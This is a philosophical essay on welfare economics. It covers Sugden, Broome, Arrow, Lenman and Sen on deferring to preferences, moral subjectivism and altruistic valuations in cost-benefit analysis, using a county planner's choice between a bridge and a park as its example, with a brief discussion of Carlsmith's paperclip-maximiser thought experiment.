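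*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and sets out limits of the opportunity approach. Bernheim suggests that economists who correct people's mistakes could also address their advice to citizens. Sugden agrees up to a point, but insists that the people who make a mistake have to recognise it as one. Norma would readily admit her mistake about the boxes. Most consumers would also admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who made firms display the important clauses. But Cass Sunstein, the co-author of *Nudge*, defends fuel-efficiency rules for cars on the ground that buyers pay too little attention to running costs, and the contractarian has no argument for those rules unless buyers agree that this is true of them.

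### Bridges, parks and other things people share

The county planner has a more basic difficulty because, as Fumagalli points out, the criterion can compare two sets of options only if one contains the other. The bridge would make new journeys possible, the park would give children somewhere to play and the rebate would let residents buy a little more of everything, so none of the three sets contains another. Counting options doesn't help much. Twenty new brands of toothpaste do not give people more opportunity than their first bus service, but it is hard to explain why without referring to what people want, and Sugden hoped to define opportunity without doing that.

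Sugden has a second standard, which applies to groups of people who trade with one another. It covers every exchange that some group could make using only what its members own. An economy meets the standard if, for each such exchange, either all the members could get their part of it at market prices or at least one of them could get something clearly better. Competitive markets meet it. Bernheim objected that an economy can only pass or fail this test. Sugden concedes the point and sketches a way to compare economies by degree. If two countries remove all barriers to trade between them, opportunity in this sense increases because their citizens can make exchanges that were impossible before. This is true even if price changes leave some individuals with fewer options, such as a weaver who now has to sell her cloth for less.

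Sugden promises recommendations that are in each person's interest as that person sees it, but he starts from what people now own. Fumagalli objects that some of those holdings result from past injustice, and that many poor or disabled people would regard agreements made on that basis as unfair. Sugden cannot easily dismiss this objection, because it relies on his own standard, which is how people see their own interests.

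A park on the flood plain raises a further problem, because the county can't provide it for one resident and not for her neighbours. Sugden follows the economists Knut Wicksell and James Buchanan, who wanted governments to supply shared goods to the extent that the people who benefit are willing to split the cost, and to charge them accordingly. Suppose a small park costs $90, and Ben would pay up to $60 for it and Ana up to $40. If Ben pays $55 and Ana pays $35, they both gain. Two neighbours can arrange this easily, but in a whole county some residents will understate how much they want the park to get a smaller bill, and others will object to paying any share.

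Shared surroundings can also change what people want. Dold and another critic, Mario Rizzo, discuss a small German town where a hypermarket opens. Sugden admits that residents might fear its effect on their preferences and still be unable to resist its low prices. He also admits that his book did not consider how the customers' new tastes might spread to everyone else. He thinks residents might vote to keep the town's traditional shops and then drive to the hypermarket. He addresses his advice to people as buyers and sellers, but doesn't claim that their preferences in that role have more authority than the ones they vote on. If he is right, the choice between the bridge and the park is largely a matter for politics.

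### Broome's two departments of democracy

A planner who leaves the choice to politics might think her job is to find out what voters want and do it. Some health economists work this way, in a field called empirical ethics. They survey the public on questions such as how much priority hospitals should give the young over the old, then use the answers to set priorities. The justification seems to be the democratic one that economists serve society and should do what it wants.

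Broome thinks this misunderstands democracy, which has at least two departments. One makes decisions, and there the people's preferences should prevail. (He sets aside the fact that elected representatives sometimes override them.) The other forms people's preferences through discussion, debate and education, to bring their beliefs nearer to the truth. This is why countries have election campaigns as well as elections. Economists mostly advise, so they belong to the second department and should "influence preferences, not take preferences for granted".

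On this view, a health economist should tell people what she knows, argue for the priority she favours and let them decide, rather than survey them before any debate and treat their answers as instructions. She knows things that they don't, such as how many years of life a treatment typically adds, and she may have thought harder about whether a year of life matters more at twenty than at eighty.

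Broome and Sugden both want economists to talk to citizens, but they disagree about what to tell them. Broome thinks people's ethical beliefs can be closer to or further from the truth. Sugden regards people's values as products of psychology and social learning and "not insights into a moral universe", so he sees no place for an expert on what they should want. The planner can use much of Broome's argument without settling this disagreement, because residents can be wrong about facts such as how often the plain floods or how many minutes the bridge would save.

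Broome's defence of advisers is weaker when nobody has a chance to answer them. An economist who publishes an article is one of many people offering advice. But if the council reads only one report on the bridge, and the planner's office wrote it, the planner can come close to making the decision while claiming only to advise.

### Why debate still needs a voting rule

Sunstein has also argued for public deliberation. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* describes his objection to the idea that governments should satisfy existing preferences as measured by willingness to pay. He argues that some preferences result from unjust conditions and that others lead people into a series of choices that harms them over a lifetime. In *Routine and Revolution*, he describes an older tradition of political thought, which he calls republican, in which political freedom lies in choosing ends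 and not just in carrying them out. A government that infers residents' ends from what they buy gives them no chance to make that choice.

Debate can also discourage people from voicing preferences that a planner would be embarrassed to count. If she adds up what residents would pay, the total includes what one man would pay to keep certain neighbours out of the park. At a public meeting he would have to defend that wish in front of those neighbours, and he might well keep quiet instead.

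The political theorist Jon Elster (1986) contrasts politics as a compromise between fixed interests with politics as a debate that aims at rational agreement. If debates always ended in agreement, nobody would need a method for combining preferences. But suppose Ana and Ben have argued for weeks with a third resident, Carla, and their rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bridge | Park | Rebate |
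| Ben | Park | Rebate | Bridge |
| Carla | Rebate | Bridge | Park |

The bridge beats the park by two votes to one, the park beats the rebate, and the rebate beats the bridge, so whichever option they pick, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and not making one person a dictator.

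David Miller (1992) argues that discussion makes such deadlocks less likely because it tends to produce "single-peaked" preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when people can place the options along a shared line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Suppose the three residents come to see their choice as one about how much to build, with the rebate at one end, the park in the middle and the bridge at the other end. Carla, who wants the least building, now ranks the park above the bridge. The park then beats each of the other options by two votes to one. The debate has made majority voting work even though the residents still have three different favourites.

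It might not have. Carla's original ranking was sensible if she wanted her money back but thought that, if the county had to build something, it should be something useful. According to *Reasoned discussion in diverse societies (2017)*, which summarises the expanded edition of Amartya Sen's book on social choice, Sen thinks that reasoned discussion and more information about people can overcome Arrow's difficulties only to some extent. That information could include the fact that Carla can't afford to heat her house, which rankings leave out. This may be a good reason to give her more weight, but the residents would still need a rule for deciding how much. In Crocker's account, Sen's idea of democracy includes decision-making as well as public discussion.

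### Acting before the debate is over

In *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, a talk for the European Commission, Sugden (2023) offers officials practical advice, while admitting that his approach "hasn't had many takers". His example is the insurance that car dealers offer with a new car. Many buyers accept an expensive policy at the dealer's but would turn down a cheaper one later. As with the apples and the Mars bars, the inconsistency doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Sugden thinks a regulator can leave that question open and deal with the dealer's temporary monopoly by making it easier for other insurers to compete.

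He also accepts that an elected government may restrict people for their own good if voters have given it a mandate. But the government should be honest about its reasons, and not say that a policy makes people better off by their own judgement when it means by the government's judgement.

The county planner can use this advice wherever she can add an option without taking another away, for instance by lifting a ban on running ferries. She needs the political process to choose between the bridge and the park. She can publish her estimates of traffic and flooding, say which project she favours and why, and give residents time to answer. The council should choose its voting rule before anyone knows which side each rule would help. If she has to act before the debate is over, she has a reason to prefer something the county can undo, such as leasing the flood plain as a park for five years.

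An unconscious patient can't choose from a wider range of treatments or discuss them, so her doctor has to rely on what she knows of the patient's wishes and on her own judgement of what would be good for the patient.

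## Does moral subjectivism support deference to preferences?

A doctor or planner who acts on her own view of what is good for people can expect somebody to ask what makes her view better than theirs. A moral subjectivist would answer that no fact does. If value judgements only reflect the attitudes of the people who make them, a planner who thinks the county needs a park has not noticed a truth that supporters of the bridge have missed. Some people take this as a reason to give residents what they want, quite apart from any political case for neutrality. Their argument goes roughly like this:

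1. There are no facts about what is good or right, only people's attitudes.
2. So nobody's attitudes are more correct than anybody else's.
3. So a planner has no justification for putting her own values ahead of the residents'.
4. So she should satisfy the attitudes that the residents have.

Lenman traces subjectivism to a reasonable suspicion of objective values. People learn about snow because it affects their senses, but it is hard to see how a value could do so. He shares the suspicion, and thinks economists may like subjectivism because it feels scientifically respectable.

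The Mises Institute's *Mises's Vision for Value-Free Economics* explains that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used "subjectivism" to mean the economist's rule of taking people's ultimate preferences as given. This is different from moral subjectivism, since an economist can follow the rule and still believe in objective values.

### The missing premise

Step 4 is about what the planner should do, so it is a value judgement. If step 1 is true, step 4 reflects the attitude of whoever asserts it. If step 2 is true, that attitude is no more correct than that of a planner who would rather ignore the residents. Step 3 also applies to the residents' values. If no fact justifies putting the planner's values first, no fact justifies putting the residents' values first either.

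The argument seems stronger than it is because of an ambiguity. *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* (Ressler, 2008) discusses a similar ambiguity that the philosopher Geoffrey Harrison identified in 1976 in arguments about moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a society's moral code. Relativists often claim that one moral system is as good as another. This might mean that the systems are equally consistent, or that the facts support neither over the other. It might also mean that they deserve equal respect, but that is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from the other reading. Similarly, a subjectivist can show that the facts favour neither the planner's values nor the residents', but she needs a further premise to show that the planner should treat them equally, let alone defer to the residents.

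Harrison's example is a doctor deciding whether to give a child a blood transfusion that the parents oppose on religious grounds. She cannot avoid taking a moral position by letting the parents decide, because that is one of her options and she needs a reason for it as much as for giving the transfusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* raises a similar difficulty about tolerance. A relativist can't consistently claim that everyone objectively ought to be tolerant. At most, the claim is true relative to some societies' codes, and it may be false relative to others.

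Subjectivism also leaves open whose attitudes the planner should satisfy. The candidates include today's residents, people downstream whom the bridge might flood, people who will live in the county in fifty years, and the planner herself. Subjectivism doesn't tell her how to weigh their attitudes against each other either. Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an "inferior" caste. He thought others could call this claim hateful but could not prove it wrong.

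One person's attitudes can conflict. Robbins observed that people want low prices as consumers and security as producers, and that as citizens they approve measures that frustrate what they want as private spenders. A planner who knows all this about Ana still has to decide which attitudes to satisfy.

Robbins had doubts about a science of values, but they did not lead him to favour what people want as consumers over what they want as citizens. If citizens chose a tariff to preserve the countryside, knowing how much more they would pay in the shops, he saw no basis for calling their choice irrational.

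### Subjectivism about morality and about well-being

Moral subjectivism is a view about what people are doing when they make value judgements. It is easy to confuse with the view that a person's well-being depends on her attitudes, which philosophers often call subjectivism too. That second view is about what makes a life go well, and someone can hold either view without the other.

A moral realist, who believes there are facts about value, can think it is a fact that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Broome rejects this preference-satisfaction theory, but he treats it as an ethical theory like any other, and says that economists need some such theory before they can use preferences to measure well-being. A moral subjectivist can hold that friendship and knowledge are good for people who don't want them, though she would add that this judgement reflects her own attitude.

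The subjectivist therefore has to decide for herself what to count as a benefit. A planner can find out what Ana enjoys, what she wants and what she has achieved, but on the subjectivist view no further fact determines which of these makes Ana's life go well. If the planner decides that Ana's life goes well when Ana gets what she wants, the planner has a reason to consult Ana's preferences. That reason comes from the planner's view of well-being, and a realist with the same view would have it too.

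### Reporting a preference and expressing one

Lenman argues that moral subjectivism gives preferences no special authority even over a single person's values. His argument depends on what it means for a value judgement to "reflect" a preference. On what he calls subjectivism proper, someone who says "Motherhood is good" is reporting that she has a preference for motherhood. On the expressivist view, she expresses the preference without reporting it. Similarly, "Snow is white" expresses a belief and is about snow, whereas "I believe that snow is white" reports the same belief and is about the speaker.

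Subjectivism proper has trouble explaining disagreement. Lenman imagines that Vito says "Motherhood is good" and Michael says "Motherhood is not good". If each is reporting his own preference, Vito means that he has a preference for motherhood and Michael means that he does not. Both reports can be true, so subjectivism implies that the two men do not disagree, which is not credible. A defender could point to the clash between their preferences, but that is where expressivists locate the disagreement.

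Lenman also argues that the usual reasons for rejecting moral realism lead to expressivism. One such reason is that accepting a value judgement tends to motivate people, while a belief alone does not. If both premises are true, value judgements are not beliefs at all, even beliefs about one's own preferences. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute both premises.

Another reason is that two people could agree about every fact of the natural world, including facts about people's preferences, and still disagree about values. If the planner and a colleague have identical, accurate lists of what every resident prefers, they can still disagree about whether to build the bridge, so the lists don't contain the answer.

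Expressivism has problems of its own. Someone who says "If gambling is wrong, then helping people to gamble is wrong" may have nothing against gambling, so it is unclear what attitude "wrong" expresses there. Many philosophers think this problem, called the Frege-Geach problem, defeats expressivism.

If they are right, a subjectivist might return to the view that value judgements report preferences. But even that view would do little to support the case for deference. A planner who says that the park is good would be reporting her own preference, not the residents' preferences. To conclude that she should satisfy everybody's preferences, she would have to generalise from what is good relative to her to what is good for society. Lenman considers the arguments for that step deeply questionable.

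### Why wanting something does not make it valuable

An expressivist can seem to be committed to the idea that preferences create value. On the simplest version of her view, "X is valuable" just expresses the speaker's desire for X. She then can't coherently say that she wants X and deny that X is valuable. Lenman replies that the same is true of beliefs, and that in both cases the appearance vanishes when the sentence is about someone else:

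| | Belief | Value |
|---|---|---|
| About oneself | If I believe that snow is white, snow is white. | If I want X, X is valuable. |
| About someone else | If Jones believes that snow is white, snow is white. | If Jones wants X, X is valuable. |

Believing that snow is white doesn't make it white, even though nobody can sensibly say "I believe that snow is white, but it isn't." Jones's beliefs about snow can also be false. The sentences about value work the same way. Lenman says that if he wanted to exterminate people of other races, that would not make it all right. An expressivist can say this too, because she is expressing her opposition to extermination even in the case where she comes to want it herself.

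A planner nearly always deals with what other people want. She can know that Ana wants the bridge and deny, without contradicting herself, that the bridge is valuable. If she accepts that Ana's wanting it makes it valuable, she is expressing her own approval of people getting what they want.

People deciding what to do seldom think about their own preferences either. In another of Lenman's examples, Vito sends his mother chocolates. An observer can explain this by saying Vito wanted to please her and believed chocolates would do it. But when Vito decided to send them, his reason was simply that they would please her. His desire may explain why that reason moved him without being part of the reason. He may even want her to have the chocolates in circumstances where he no longer cared about pleasing her, which would make no sense if he valued the gift only as a way to satisfy his own desire.

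Scanlon and Broome similarly argue that preferences should be judged by what is good. Lenman shows that even someone who denies that there are facts about value can agree with them. An expressivist can criticise her own preferences and give them up for good reasons, because her value judgements are about things like chocolates, mothers and parks, not about her state of mind. She has to do the difficult thinking before she has a complete ranking, so a utility function can summarise the result but can't help her reach it.

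People also want things that they don't value. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. He desperately wants his next dose, but he also wants this craving not to govern what he does. A subjectivist can allow for this by saying that value judgements reflect only some of a person's attitudes, such as those that survive the person's own criticism. But then she has no reason to defer to preferences in general, let alone to everything people buy. Even if values are only attitudes, a planner who inferred the addict's values from his spending would get them wrong.

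### What a subjectivist can still say for deference

A subjectivist can consistently add the missing premise as a value of her own. She may strongly object to officials who override people's wishes, and most of the people around her may object too. When she says that planners should defer, she expresses this attitude, and she doesn't need a moral fact to back it up. However, people who dislike such officials usually also dislike cruelty and unfairness, so the attitudes they share are likely to support only limited deference.

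The philosopher David Wong proposed a premise of this kind in 1984. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his "justification principle" forbids people to interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to those others if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, facts and logic may give a society that restricts the press for the good of the community no reason to change, so a society that values free speech could not justify interfering with it. The principle therefore rules out more interference if relativism is true than it otherwise would.

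Wong took the principle from Immanuel Kant, who was not a relativist, and relativism alone gives no reason to accept it. The principle also concerns interference, so, like the objection to paternalism, it helps more in deciding whether to ban a ferry than in choosing between a bridge and a park.

Subjectivism might make people more tolerant even if it gives them no reason to be. The philosopher Edward Westermarck predicted in 1932 that people who gave up on an absolute moral standard would become more tolerant and more critical in their judgements. W. T. Stace replied, in a passage quoted by Ressler, that such people would end up tolerating widow-burning and slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that relativists are more tolerant than people who believe in objective moral truths. Such evidence counts in favour of relativism only for those who already think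 tolerance is good. Even a tolerant planner may decline to maximise the satisfaction of preferences.

Another reason to defer is humility. Many moral questions are hard, and Lenman notes that people who are "neither knaves nor fools" go on disagreeing about them. He calls this attitude caution and distinguishes it from scepticism about moral facts. A planner can be cautious whatever she thinks about the nature of morality, and caution comes more easily to a realist, who can say exactly what she might be wrong about. An expressivist needs a more complicated account, perhaps that her attitudes might change for the better if she knew more. Humility is a good reason for the planner to listen to residents, but it doesn't show that their present preferences are the right objective, because they may also be wrong about what matters.

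A subjectivist could also defend deference as a bargain. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that some moral judgements rest on agreements reached by something like bargaining. People who can't agree about values might still agree to give some weight to one another's preferences, because each prefers that to a fight. Robbins imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation, and doubted that it could produce an agreed document on the ethics of lending at interest. When people disagree about ends, he wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine—or live and let live", depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the opponents are.

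Because the terms of the bargain depend on each party's strength, people with little power may be prudent to accept poor ones, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it is not obvious that such an agreement has any moral authority. It is also unclear why anyone should keep an agreement once it stops suiting her, unless she already thinks that people ought to keep their agreements. Future residents can't take part in the bargain. The people who do take part may not choose to maximise total satisfaction, since each would probably want protections that the others could not outvote or outbid.

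### What to get Clippy

Most residents want things that the planner can easily understand, such as shorter drives and places for children to play, so it is hard to tell whether she favours satisfying preferences as such or only the ones she finds sensible. Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* considers a stranger case. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, use it as an example of a powerful agent whose goals are alien to humans.

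Suppose an altruist who accepts moral subjectivism wants to give Clippy a present. She could choose something she considers good for it, such as pleasure or friendship. But Clippy has no use for these, and she doesn't believe any moral fact makes her right and Clippy wrong. She would be like a grandmother who gives a boy a guide to wildflowers when he badly wants a games console. A realist grandmother can believe the guide really is better for him. A subjectivist has only her own wishes for the boy to weigh against his, so it may seem more generous to give him the console, and to give Clippy a box of paperclips.

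An altruist who always reasoned like this would become a preference utilitarian, aiming to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, whatever they are. Carlsmith understands why this attracts people who deny that there are moral facts. They may dislike imposing an arbitrary will on the world, and a combination of everybody's wills can seem less arbitrary than their own. But he thinks the view becomes less attractive once we consider the preferences of paperclip maximisers, merely possible people and sadists.

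A single box of paperclips costs little. But suppose that distant star systems contain so many agents like Clippy that their preferences outweigh those of everyone on Earth. The altruist would have to stop curing diseases and build paperclip factories, even if the distant agents would never find out. If she also counts agents who might exist but don't, she has to consider every goal an agent could have. Now suppose that a huge number of sadists want somebody to suffer in a desert that none of them will ever see. If their combined preferences are strong enough, she has to arrange the suffering. She can exclude sadistic preferences only by relying on her own values, which is what she had hoped to avoid.

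A determined preference utilitarian could accept all of this, and subjectivism would not imply that she was mistaken. But an altruist who finds herself unwilling to serve the sadists has learned something important about her own values. A realist might suspect that this reluctance is a prejudice that hides the moral truth. A subjectivist thinks there is no such truth, so she has less reason to set her own reluctance aside for the sake of a tidy theory.

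Carlsmith does not dismiss Clippy's preferences entirely. He thinks decent people give some weight to what others want, even when they don't see the point of it. As an example, he imagines law-abiding, cooperative humans who spend their own money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. He thinks their neighbours should leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector. But he would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach went into paperclips, even if these people acquired the resources fairly.

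Carlsmith respects people's freedom to pursue odd goals without adopting those goals himself. A county could likewise let a resident store paperclips in his garage but decline to build him a warehouse. Carlsmith admits that this tolerance takes a moral stand and is not neutral between all values. He is also unsure of its limits. He is more willing than most people to extend it to an AI that may not be conscious, but he has no settled account of which agents qualify.

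### What would settle the dispute

A defender of the argument from moral subjectivism would have to show that a subjectivist planner who overrides the residents is making a mistake, such as contradicting herself or misunderstanding what a value judgement is, and not just acting on values the defender dislikes. Lenman's discussion gives good reason to doubt that anyone can show this, since an expressivist can consistently value things that other people don't want. Without such a proof, the defender has to argue for deference as a value, by pointing to what happens when officials ignore people and by testing the principle on difficult cases like the sadists. Realists and subjectivists can both take part in that argument.

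Refuting subjectivism would not refute deference either. If there are facts about value, one of them may be that governments wrong people by overriding their preferences, or that satisfying preferences is what makes lives go well. The American philosopher Mark Sagoff attacked cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy partly by defending objective values and partly by defending democratic deliberation. Lenman, who also criticizes the method, thinks only the argument about democracy matters here, and that moral realism as such does very little to undermine cost-benefit analysis. Even if a planner is certain that the park is objectively better, she needs the authority to overrule residents who voted for the bridge, and proving that moral facts exist would not give her that authority.

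## Do ethical choices measure the chooser's well-being?

Residents have moral views and act on them, whether or not there are moral facts. A man who never uses parks might vote for this one because he thinks children on the poor side of the county deserve somewhere to play. If the planner infers his preferences from his choices and assumes that satisfying them makes him better off, she will record the park as a benefit to him. She is then using one ranking to represent what he chooses, what is good for him and what he thinks is right. These rarely differ when someone picks a snack, but they can differ a lot when someone gives to charity, keeps an inconvenient promise or votes for a tax that will pay for other people's schools.

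A planner who assumes that people's ethical choices measure their own well-being can mistake a sacrifice for a gain. She can also count some people's interests more than once, first for the people themselves and again for everyone who cares about them.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two ways concern for others can move people to act. Someone acts from sympathy when other people's happiness or suffering affects her own welfare, and from commitment when her reason for acting has nothing to do with her welfare. His example, which *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes, is a person who learns about the torture of others. She feels sympathy if the knowledge makes her sick, and has a commitment if she feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

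As Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), economists can accommodate sympathy fairly easily. A woman who helps a neighbour because his distress upsets her gets some relief in return, so helping may be the option that leaves her best off. A committed person may help even though it leaves her worse off. (Sen also thought that commitment involves counter-preferential choice, which is a further claim and a more disputed one.)

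Many acts involve both motives. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, points out that when another person's pain upsets us, we are often already responding to it morally. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the motives differ in the reason a person acts on, not in the welfare she expects. A woman who breaks up a fight because it is wrong may feel relieved afterwards, even though she didn't act to get that relief. The relief benefits her, but the risk she took in stepping in doesn't measure how much.

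### Paying for a lake one will never visit

Environmental economists face this problem when they estimate "existence value", which is what people would give up to protect a place or species they will never see. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, notes that market choices don't generally reveal this value. Economists therefore ask people in a survey what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation.

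Broome describes how an analyst might value an unpolluted lake. She asks people what they would pay to preserve it, apart from any benefit they get from swimming in it, drinking its water or looking at it, and then adds up the answers. Broome objects that adding them makes sense only if each amount measures a benefit to the person who would pay it. When Greenpeace asked him to help save the Atlantic from oil exploration, it told him about the area's purity and its whales. He thought about how valuable a clean ocean was and how much someone in his circumstances ought to give. Greenpeace never suggested that the clean Atlantic was good for him, and as far as he can tell it isn't.

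An economist can reply that the total people would pay has another use. Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $20 to protect a lake, and protecting it costs $15,000. If the county charges each resident $15, each gets something they consider worth the money, whatever their reasons. This is a good defence when the people who care about the lake also pay for it. But suppose the residents pay nothing and a farmer has to give up $15,000 of income instead. The analyst then weighs his loss against $20,000 that reflects other people's convictions about nature, as if both amounts measured how well somebody's life was going.

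Mark Sagoff objects that such surveys treat judgements as wants. A resident who says that the county ought to protect the lake is making a claim that others can dispute. An economist who asks only what she would pay learns how much she wants the lake protected, but not whether she is right. Nobody would decide a criminal trial by asking jurors how much a conviction was worth to them, because their answers would not show whether the defendant was guilty.

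There is some evidence for Sagoff's charge. The economist Karine Nyborg notes that several surveys have traced a large part of what people would pay to altruism or moral commitment. In one case, Stevens, More and Glass went back to people who had said what they would contribute to a fund for bald eagles, Atlantic salmon, wild turkeys or coyotes, and asked them why. As Bergstrom reports in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004), about 40 per cent said they wanted to do their "fair share". Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or of having contributed to a good cause. These pleasures are benefits to the people who feel them. A fair share is different, because it depends on how many people contribute. If a programme has a fixed cost and twice as many people agree to pay, each person's share halves, even though they care about the animals as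 much as before.

### Counting one gain twice

Even when people care only about how well others are doing, adding the value they place on others' benefits to a project's total benefits can give the wrong answer. Suppose a project would give Ana something worth $10 to her and cost her $12 in tax. Ben gets nothing from it himself, but he wants Ana to do well and would pay $6 for her to have the benefit. An analyst who adds up what they would pay gets $16, which is more than the $12 cost, so the project passes. But it would leave Ana $2 worse off, so Ben has no reason to support it, because he cares about how well she is doing.

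The analyst has counted Ben's concern about what Ana gains and forgotten his concern about what she pays. If a $10 gain to Ana is worth $6 to him, then each dollar she gains or loses is worth 60 cents to him, and her net loss of $2 is as bad for him as losing $1.20 of his own. It doesn't help if Ben pays part of the tax. If he pays *b* dollars of it, the results are:

Ana's gain = *b* − 2

Ben's gain = 0.6(*b* − 2) − *b* = −0.4*b* − 1.2

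Ana comes out ahead only if Ben pays more than $2, and Ben comes out behind whatever he pays.

Bergstrom proves a more general result about people whose altruism is "pure", meaning that they care about others' well-being as those others see it. If the total that people would pay for their own benefit alone exceeds a project's cost, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everybody better off, and pure altruists will welcome this too. A project that fails this test may still be acceptable to everyone, because people who care about one another will sometimes accept a loss for someone else's sake. But Bergstrom shows that, for small changes, the test still correctly shows whether a change is worthwhile, under fairly weak technical conditions and as long as people have already made any gifts of money that everyone would welcome.

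Economists disagree about how much altruistic valuations should count. Paul Milgrom thinks analysts should count only private valuations, while Michael Hanemann replies that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. Johansson (1992), in *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis*, derives different rules for different kinds of altruism, and the kind does matter. Suppose the $10 benefit is a safety device for Ana's car, and Ben cares about her safety but not about her money. He would still say $6. But if he pays $5 and Ana pays $7, each now gets something they consider worth the price, so the analyst is right to approve the project. Ben's attitude is extreme. For people who give others' safety extra weight but also care what those others pay, Michael Jones-Lee found that the right total lies between the sum of private valuations and the sum that includes everyone's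 altruism.

Concern for others can add a lot to what people would pay. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a particular hazard. On average, they said they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for everyone in the country. The United States had nearly forty times as many people as North Carolina, so the answers can't have reflected a fixed amount of concern for each person. They look more like what someone thinks is reasonable to give to a good cause.

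### Can anyone knowingly choose what is worse for her?

The advice to count only private benefits assumes that a person's own good is separate from her concern for others. The simplest preference-satisfaction theory leaves no room for that separation, because whatever she prefers is automatically good for her. Sen called this "definitional egoism", a label that Hart and Latacz-Lohmann connect with the way economists treat environmental values. In 1980, the philosopher Mark Overvold developed the complaint into an argument against the theory, and L. W. Sumner and others have made similar ones. In steps:

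1. Suppose that the life a fully informed person most prefers is the life that is best for her.
2. When she acts voluntarily, she does what she most prefers.
3. So when she is fully informed and acts voluntarily, she does what is best for her.
4. An act is a self-sacrifice only if she could have done something that was better for her.
5. So nobody can sacrifice herself voluntarily and with full information.
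6. But people can do this, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

In Overvold's example, a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He can't afford it, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy lives. He has plainly sacrificed something for their sake. Yet if he knew how both futures would go and preferred the one in which he dies, the theory implies that it was better for him.

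In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) replies that a preference theorist should reject step 1. She should compare how well each life would satisfy all the desires the father would have during it, rather than ask him which life he prefers. If he had lived, he would have felt guilty about the college for a while, got over it and enjoyed many more years of getting things he wanted. The longer life would therefore have been better for him, even though he knowingly chose the shorter one.

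Heathwood argues that a person can prefer a life that satisfies fewer of her own desires. He gives the example of a good Samaritan who must choose between two futures. In one, she lives in decadence and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer minds their misery. In the other, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she no longer cares that they do. She can see that the first would satisfy far more of her desires and still choose the second.

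A harder case is a single evening when Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends but works at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays there all evening, she presumably wants to be there more than at the disco, so she seems to get more of what she wants and to sacrifice nothing. Heathwood replies that this compares the wrong desires. At the disco she would have wanted to hear a particular song and dance with a particular partner, and getting those things might have satisfied her more than the soup kitchen did.

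This is a good defence of the preference-satisfaction theory, but it makes the theory much harder for a planner to use. Neither the father's choice nor Alice's shows which option was better for the person who made it. To find out, the planner would need to know what they would have wanted in a future that never happened. Heathwood also counts desires about other people and distant things, so on his theory a clean Atlantic might be good for Broome after all. But the size of Broome's donation would not measure how good it is for him, because he chose the amount by thinking about whales and his finances.

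### Leaving some preferences out

Counting every preference as part of the well-being of the person who has it can also penalise people for being fair. Sobel discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would eagerly take the whole cake if Iago's part would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers an even split because it is fair. A planner who goes halfway between their preferences gives Iago three quarters. Sobel adds that if Desdemona believes morality requires this kind of compromise, she will come to prefer only a quarter. The planner will then split the difference again, and her share will shrink to an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. Replying to Gibbard, Kenneth Arrow wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but admitted he found it hard to state a coherent position.

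An obvious remedy is to leave Desdemona's preference for fairness out of the calculation. John Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from their ethical preferences. Ethical preferences rank states of society impartially, as a person would if she had an equal chance of being anyone in each state. In his theory, the planner adds up only the personal preferences. Desdemona's appetite for cake then counts as much as Iago's, and they get half each.

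Harsanyi also left out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person is no reason to help him hurt another. The principle is sensible, but the planner often can't tell from a choice whether it applies. If two residents vote for a tax on large houses, one may do so because he thinks it is fair and the other because he resents his neighbours.

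In the 1970s, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will have or enjoy himself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who don't swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts the non-swimmers' preferences, the swimmers benefit from their admirers' wishes as well as their own. Dworkin objected that this gives some people more than an equal say because others think well of them. He therefore opposed counting external preferences, whether kind or hostile.

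Dworkin admitted that the two kinds can be hard to separate. The resident who wants to keep certain neighbours out of the park may say truthfully that he would enjoy his walks more without them. That is a personal preference about his own walks, but he has it only because of what he thinks of those neighbours. If the planner asks him only how much he would enjoy the park, his hostility will affect his answer.

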